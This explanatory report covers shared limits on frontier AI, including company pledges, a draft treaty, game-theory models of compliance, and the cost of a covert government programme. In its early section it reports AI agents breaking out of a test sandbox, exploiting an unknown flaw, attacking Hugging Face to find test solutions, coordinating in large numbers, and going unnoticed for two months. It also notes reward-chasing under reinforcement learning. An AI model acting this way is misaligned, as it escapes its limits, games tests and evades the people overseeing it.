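# Whether Other Governments, or Agencies Such as the NSA, Would Keep to Shared Limits on Frontier AI

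## What shared limits on frontier AI would be, and whom they would bind

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, do nearly all of that work. A shared limit is a restriction on this work that several states accept together, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model or a ceiling on what a model can do. By early December 2026, no states had agreed to one. But that year company staff and chief executives proposed several schemes for slowing frontier development, and researchers had already drafted a full treaty.

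The schemes differ in what they would restrict, and even more in whom they would bind. The second difference matters a good deal because a rule for companies leaves open what a government, or an intelligence agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), may do on its own machines.

### Compute, FLOP and chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Compute is the computing work used in this training or in running the model afterwards. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

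Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 300 years to train R1, and a thousand chips would need about four months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

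Compute appeals to people who draft limits because it leaves physical traces, since frontier work takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because training methods keep improving and the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year.

### Why limits came onto the agenda in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, says he changed his mind because AI was by then speeding up the development of its own successors, and because of an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

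OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The models were working through ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they used a previously unknown flaw on their way to a machine with internet access, then concluded that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. Mother Jones's *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that around 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had worked together, and that some had given up their own success for the group's. OpenAI confined METR's inquiry to the week of the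 attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

About a week after the disclosure, staff of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The website listed 1,171 signatories at one point, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 soon afterwards. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. It left open when those tools should be used. Some signatories still had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely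 difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach seemed better than a panicked one.

The letter binds nobody, but the signatories' reason for needing government bears on whether shared limits would be kept. They said that every company and every country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

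### Proposals that would bind companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan in September. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Coordination between states begins only in the third step, when the United States and other democracies try to work with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

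So the part of the plan that would create a shared limit is the least worked out, and it comes with a condition. The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei opposes any slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backs continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing would therefore be making an agreement with a party openly trying to keep it behind.

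The sequel is more exact, and more domestic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation in November, while repeating that a halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as when they release it.
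- Government bodies, or third parties with a government licence, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
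- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards had fallen behind its abilities.

Anthropic is trying a weaker version of the fourth rule, with a 14-day wait. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January.

All five principles address companies that build models at or near the frontier. An earlier Anthropic framework covered companies that exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A similar law could impose strict limits on Anthropic and OpenAI without restricting what the NSA trains, unless Congress included the agency. It also would not bind foreign governments.

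The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only one of these documents that a head of government has signed, is less demanding. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page text sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. *US AI accord*, in Business Standard, notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

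Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though the signatories left room to turn its measures into law later. The four layers concern how a company supervises its models and do not limit how capable those models may become. Because the duties fall on companies, the president's signature does not commit the US government to anything in its own AI work.

OpenAI's proposal does contain a ceiling. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for measuring progress by perplexity, that is, by how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower figure means better prediction:

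log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The company's latest models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki argues that new abilities, most recently in mathematics and hacking, have appeared alongside these seemingly small improvements, and that nobody could predict the score at which each would emerge.

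Developers would therefore promise not to pass an agreed score until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a "concrete milestone", as Mint quoted in *Explained*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed people and to loosen the limits as safeguards improve, NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman described an agreement among laboratories. They named no verifier or penalty and gave governments no particular role, as Diario TI observed in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

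Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that the measure would be easy to game. The trouble is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It can raise ability a great deal and leave the pretraining loss where it was. Kaplan compared loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

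| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expects that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He proposes instead a combination of ability tests on the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how far AI speeds up research, resident auditors, and a delay before internal use.

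Pachocki had already conceded part of this, including that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. Scores are also hard to verify between states, because an inspector has to run a model to check its perplexity score, and a government with a secret model would be very unlikely to hand it over.

### A treaty that would bind states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement between governments, led by the United States and China, to prevent the creation of superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would halt development of such systems, rather than just pace it, until researchers know how to build them safely, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI during the halt.

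The main limits would be two thresholds on training compute. States would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute. Kaplan's figure for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 is less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less, which suggests how far the threshold may be below the present frontier.

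A limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions used above for R1, 16 such chips would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years. The number is set so that a small unmonitored cluster could do modest work but could not train a forbidden model in any useful time. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since otherwise developers could keep advancing without exceeding the compute cap.

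These obligations fall on states, and one of the draft's main aims is to assure each party that the others have no secret projects. A training run above the threshold would put the United States in breach whether the NSA or OpenAI carried it out. Intelligence agencies, along with police, inspectors and whistleblowers, would also help to locate the world's AI chips. The agencies would therefore do much of the searching for others' hidden programmes, though they perhaps have the most to gain from running their own.

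Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The drawbacks they list include the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. Both would matter to the officials who had to approve the treaty.

### Four courses open to a government

If a limit on states came into force, a government could join and comply, join and cheat, join with an exemption for some of its own work, or stay out. The question of whether it would adhere means something different in each case. A state's civilian ministries can also comply while one of its agencies does something else.

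A government that joins and complies has to keep complying year after year, and give something up to do so. OpenAI was in a similar position in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company spoke of a "real competitive cost" and complained that it could not tell whether rivals were keeping comparable standards. Whether a state in that position keeps complying depends on how long it will accept the sacrifice and on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

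A state's signature is weak evidence that it will not cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and kept running a large secret weapons programme. The equivalent for AI would be a covert programme, in which a state claims to keep the limit while hiding frontier development, for instance a training run of 10^25 FLOP on undeclared chips. Whether a government would try this depends on what it expects to gain, how many chips it could hide and for how long, and what would happen to it if others found out.

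A state with an exemption from a shared limit can use the exemption without breaking any promise to its partners. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a ministry that runs such a system does not violate the Act. If a shared limit contained a similar clause, the NSA could train a frontier model and the United States would still be in compliance. It would therefore be important to examine the clause's wording and who had insisted on it.

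A party that stays out of an agreement has made no promise to keep or break. The White House Accord is a small example among companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nadella did not seem to oppose the aim, since he welcomed "deliberate pacing" in a post that The Free Press Journal mentions in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. When a state stays outside a treaty, the question is whether the members can get it to join or restrain it, and whether they would keep to the limit themselves if they could do neither. Scher and colleagues propose offering outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions on those that still refuse.

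## When keeping a limit pays a government better than breaking it

A government that has signed a shared limit has to decide, year after year, whether to keep it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause on 8 September 2026, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bessent may be right about China, but whether it follows that the United States can't pause depends on how each government ranks four possible outcomes.

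### Restraint and racing

Suppose two states can each either keep to the limit or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | R (mutual restraint) | S (left behind) |
| This state races | T (a lead) | P (an open race) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best if it races while the other restrains itself (T), second best if both restrain themselves (R), third best if both race (P), and worst if it restrains itself while the other races (S). Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get P, although both would prefer R.

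In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a state gains more from mutual restraint (R) than from racing while the other restrains (T). Each state then does best by doing what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone, so the states can still end up racing if they doubt each other.

The risk of a disaster that would hit both states, whoever caused it, can turn the first game into the second. For example, the invented payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 make a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that racing by either state creates a risk of losing control of AI, which lowers each state's expected payoff by 3. T falls to 2, P to −2 and S to −3, while R stays at 3. A state that expects the other to restrain itself no longer has a reason to race. A state that expects the other to race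 still has one, because it faces the risk either way.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive this in general form for the research organisation RAND. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

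(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger than the left-hand side, which is what acceleration adds to a country's expected winnings. With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left-hand side is 12, so mutual restraint is stable once the expected shared loss exceeds 12. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race can create conditions for cooperation.

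*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the value of a mutual pause at zero, the value of winning safely at W and the loss from disaster at D. In this model, racing against a restrained rival becomes worse than pausing when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, because a state is not at risk of losing while its rival holds back.

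Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. A state needs superintelligence first only if it brings a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage gives a rival good reason to attack the project before it is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of war, saying that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in one. A decisive advantage also implies a sudden leap in ability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the system were controlled, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.

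Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. With those payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to exceed one half. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order but gives mutual restraint 5 and racing alone 3, a smaller gap.

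But belief in catastrophe is not enough by itself to make a government hold back. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they build. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, and verification could give them reason to think so.

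Other work ranks the payoffs less hopefully. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any unilateral pause makes the country less secure and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. This follows because the definition leaves out disaster, on the grounds that domination is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one. Some leaders may well think this way.

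*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players score 2 points each per round and two safe players only 1, an ordering called deadlock. But the risk of disaster builds up over the race. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players therefore do better by playing safe once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, even though the unsafe move still scores more in each round.

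### The condition for compliance

For a state considering a covert programme, T depends on several things that a treaty can change. The state does best to keep the limit if

R ≥ (1 − q)G − qL − C − dD

where

- R is the value of mutual restraint
- G is the gain from a lead that nobody detects in time
- q is the chance that others detect the programme in time to stop it paying off
- L is the penalty if they do
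- C is the cost of the programme
- d is the chance of disaster that the programme adds
- D is the harm a disaster would do to this state.

The state bears C whether or not anyone finds the programme. The formula also counts all of dD in both cases. This is a simplification, because early discovery might end the work before it became dangerous.

Take invented numbers in arbitrary units: R = 10, G = 60, L = 40, C = 5 and no disaster term. The right-hand side is then 55 − 100q, which equals 10 when q is 0.45. So the state complies if it expects at least a 45% chance of detection in time. If the added risk of disaster costs it 10, the break-even chance falls to 35%. In general,

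break-even q = (G − C − dD − R) / (G + L)

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the first example | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Disaster term (dD) of 10 | 35% |
| Disaster term (dD) of 45 | 0% |
| Penalty (L) of 0 | 75% |
| Penalty (L) of 80 | 32% |
| Programme cost (C) of 15 | 35% |
| Gain (G) of 30 | 21% |

When the disaster term reaches 45, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the state would keep the limit even if nobody could detect cheating. Below 45, detection and penalties have to supply the rest of the incentive. These numbers are invented, so evidence is needed to establish what a programme really costs, how often inspectors would find one and which penalties other states would impose.

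R is worth 10 here only if the other side is also restraining itself. A state that suspects its partner of cheating should replace R with a value closer to S, and may then decide to race no matter how likely its own programme is to be found. Inspections therefore have to reassure each state that the others are complying, as well as deter it from cheating.

Governments also make this decision repeatedly. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and collect returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If one country accelerates, both accelerate from then on. This threat keeps both at the baseline pace if joint restraint brings better interim returns than joint racing and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. By the same logic, a limit would be hardest to keep when leaders thought AGI was near, because they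 would have little future cooperation to lose.

### Self-interest in place of trust

The condition does not require the parties to trust each other's intentions. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact on this basis. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying, which means raising q and L. She would also narrow what the parties must agree on by having them settle on warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or an unusual rise in compute, and slow specified work when those signs appeared.

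The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power, and that a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. It suspects that Beijing sees more danger in an American laboratory rushing out a model than in China's own companies, which Beijing believes it has under control. If so, Beijing has a strong reason to want American restraint but a weaker one to restrain itself, because a government confident in its own laboratories will estimate d as low for its own programme. Self-interest can then replace trust only if q and L are large enough to make up for the low d.

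Detection also has to come soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

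The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk the firms race, and at high risk pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but it still makes slowing down alone the worse choice.

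Fudenberg and Koh then assume that neither firm can see the other's progress for a fixed period. If safety advances at half of full speed and the period is six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the other can respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the period is short enough, while at high risk it survives however long the period is. For a treaty, q should therefore count only cheating that is discovered before the lead becomes useful.

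### More competitors, and more knowledge of them

An older model seems to count against openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a random level of skill and let it choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Every team has the same level of enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

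Their formulas give the following risks of disaster at maximum enmity, when skill can vary by up to twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and so does more enmity between them. This favours agreeing on a limit while only a few states can build frontier AI. But when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

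In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team that can see a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead, so the teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's skill. But these teams choose only once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can't respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and earlier knowledge helps. Inspectors of a shared limit would therefore do best to show whether each state is complying while revealing as little as possible about how capable its systems are.

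### When the race is already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the prospect of even an enormous disaster will not stop states that are already racing. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI takes all or nearly all of the prize, but both states suffer equally if the system is unsafe. The expected loss from disaster is therefore the same whether a state comes first or second, so it does not affect which place the state prefers.

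Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of being safe, costs 10 to build and would do 100 of harm to each state if it failed (these numbers are again invented). For a state with no rival, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120. But a state that expects its rival to deploy will go first for any prize above 20. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". It widens as the potential harm grows, and also when each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, since each can then tell itself that it is protecting the world by winning.

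This is compatible with Abraham and colleagues' result, and Tan explains the difference in much the same way. Abraham and colleagues ask whether two states would start racing, while Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate by default. In the compliance condition, d is the *added* chance of disaster, which is close to zero if the rival is about to run the same risk anyway. Fear of disaster should therefore do more to preserve a limit already in force than to bring one about during a race.

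Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that one state's caution does not reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a cautious state may still win, and that no disaster occurs if it does. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from expert surveys.

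In a winner-takes-all race between two equal rivals, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser still got 30% of the prize, those thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

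Unequal rivals are harder to hold to a limit. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy. The leader then pauses once the ratio reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The follower keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. A limit between them may therefore require stronger verification of the follower or giving it a larger share of the benefits. Tan also favours such sharing. In the example above, the losing state would need about 45% of the prize to close the suicide region.

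### Divided governments, disputed risks and doubtful prizes

All these models treat a country as one rational decision-maker, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it is not. The party in power in Washington, for instance, also faces a presidential election every four years and may choose what helps it now over what serves the country later. An official can also gain from a covert programme while others bear the penalty if it is discovered. If the person deciding would bear only 10 of the 40 in penalties in the first example, the break-even chance of detection rises from 45% to 64%.

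The condition is still usable if applied to whoever actually decides. It may hold for a president but not for an intelligence agency in the same country, or the reverse. The limit is secure only if the condition holds for everyone who could start a programme without the others' consent.

Leaders also disagree about d. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, which is doubtful because some officials take loss of control seriously and others hardly mention it. A government might even believe that its own programme made disaster less likely by keeping a careless rival from developing the technology first. If it valued that benefit at 10, its break-even chance would be 55%.

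The parties can have a stable limit without settling this argument. If verification is good enough for the government that needs a 55% chance of detection to keep to the limit, it will also be good enough for the one that needs 35%. But it requires more intrusive inspection, which the less worried government may be the first to resist.

A lead may also be worth less than governments suppose. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in, by how much and for how long. One country may have the best model while the other has AI working in more of its factories, and the next release can reverse the order. Even with better AI, drones still need minerals, factories and trained units. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improves gradually, rivals can keep pace and nobody gains a decisive advantage. Abraham and colleagues allow that the second country to arrive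 might do better than the first.

If these doubts are justified, they strengthen the case for compliance, since halving G in the first example cuts the break-even chance to 21%. But governments act on the value they expect. Amodei, whom Bauschard is answering, believes that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard grants that a system would be a serious advantage if it could attack the other side's weapons and infrastructure without being detected or countered.

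If a government has less to gain from breaking the limit, doing so may also be less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden leap that would make a lead decisive would also make the technology hard to control, so a government that doubts a lead would be decisive will probably doubt the danger as well. In the example, though, a gain of 30 with no added risk of disaster still requires only a 21% chance of detection to deter a breach, compared with 35% for a gain of 60 with a disaster term of 10.

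## What a frontier programme costs and who can pay for one

A government that breaks a limit has to pay for its own programme, and that cost is C in the compliance condition. If it is high enough, most governments can't consider a breach. Published figures vary from a few hundred million dollars to almost a trillion, largely because some describe one training run and others a company's commitments over many years.

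### One run and a whole organisation

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's chips and spending:

cost = FLOP / (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of the peak speed of a chip about as fast as an H100, and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, costs between $120 million and $560 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also puts the cost of the most expensive runs up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

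Dozens of governments could afford that. But a developer also has to run experiments at many scales to decide what to train, and it trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared this wider research spending with the cost of the final training runs for released models at OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
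|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

So for each dollar that OpenAI spent on a final run, it spent about nine on other research computing.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, an annual rate of about $12 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).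 If that split still holds, OpenAI's research compute costs about $25 billion a year. On these figures, a state that wanted a frontier laboratory but no public chatbot would have needed about $12 billion to $25 billion for compute in 2026.

The cost of a frontier programme is rising fast. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its IPO filing disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* later put the total at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Much of this capacity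 will serve customers, so the total greatly overstates what a government would need to spend on research alone.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion nearly covered its operating expenses, and the company still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. A covert programme could not sell its models, so the government behind it would have to pay for everything.

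### Where the money goes

Most of the cost is hardware. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to chips and other computing equipment and $14 billion to the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land. Epoch AI also models the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site, spreading the capital over its useful life, and gets $8.5 billion. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the owner replaces the equipment after three years and falls to about $7 billion if the owner replaces it after seven.

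Under the model's assumptions about price and use, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. Getting a gigawatt connected in one place may be harder than paying for the electricity.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Today's laboratories are much bigger. Mint gives Anthropic's revenue per employee over the past year as $6.6 million, which implies a workforce of about 5,300. If each employee cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the payroll would be around $5 billion. A state without customers to serve could manage with fewer people.

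Data and training environments are the least visible expense. Environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's three main cost categories are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so spending on data and environments is included in research and development and not shown separately. The compute figures above already include some of this spending, because developers use existing models to generate synthetic training data.

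### Two clusters set against public budgets

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts and, at Epoch AI's typical price, costs about $4.4 billion to build. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, for a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, implies a yearly cost of about $1.1 billion. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. It would take seven hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

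The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt of power, and a cluster of that size costs roughly $44 billion to build and $8.5 billion a year to own and run.

Actual sites suggest that the smaller estimate is about right for American buyers, though a little low on power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) puts the first Colossus at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts in March 2025. China pays more for the same computing. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Scaled up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the site would need 210 megawatts and cost $7.9 billion.

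The table compares these yearly costs with public budgets. The defence figures are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for 2024. The US intelligence total is the published figure for fiscal 2024, which combines $76.5 billion for national programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones. The NSA's budget is secret, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that it requested $10.8 billion for fiscal 2013, about a fifth of the total for national programmes. If the agency kept that share, it had around $16 billion in 2024.

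| Budget | 100,000 H100s ($1.1 billion a year) | One-gigawatt cluster ($8.5 billion) | Frontier research compute ($12–25 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
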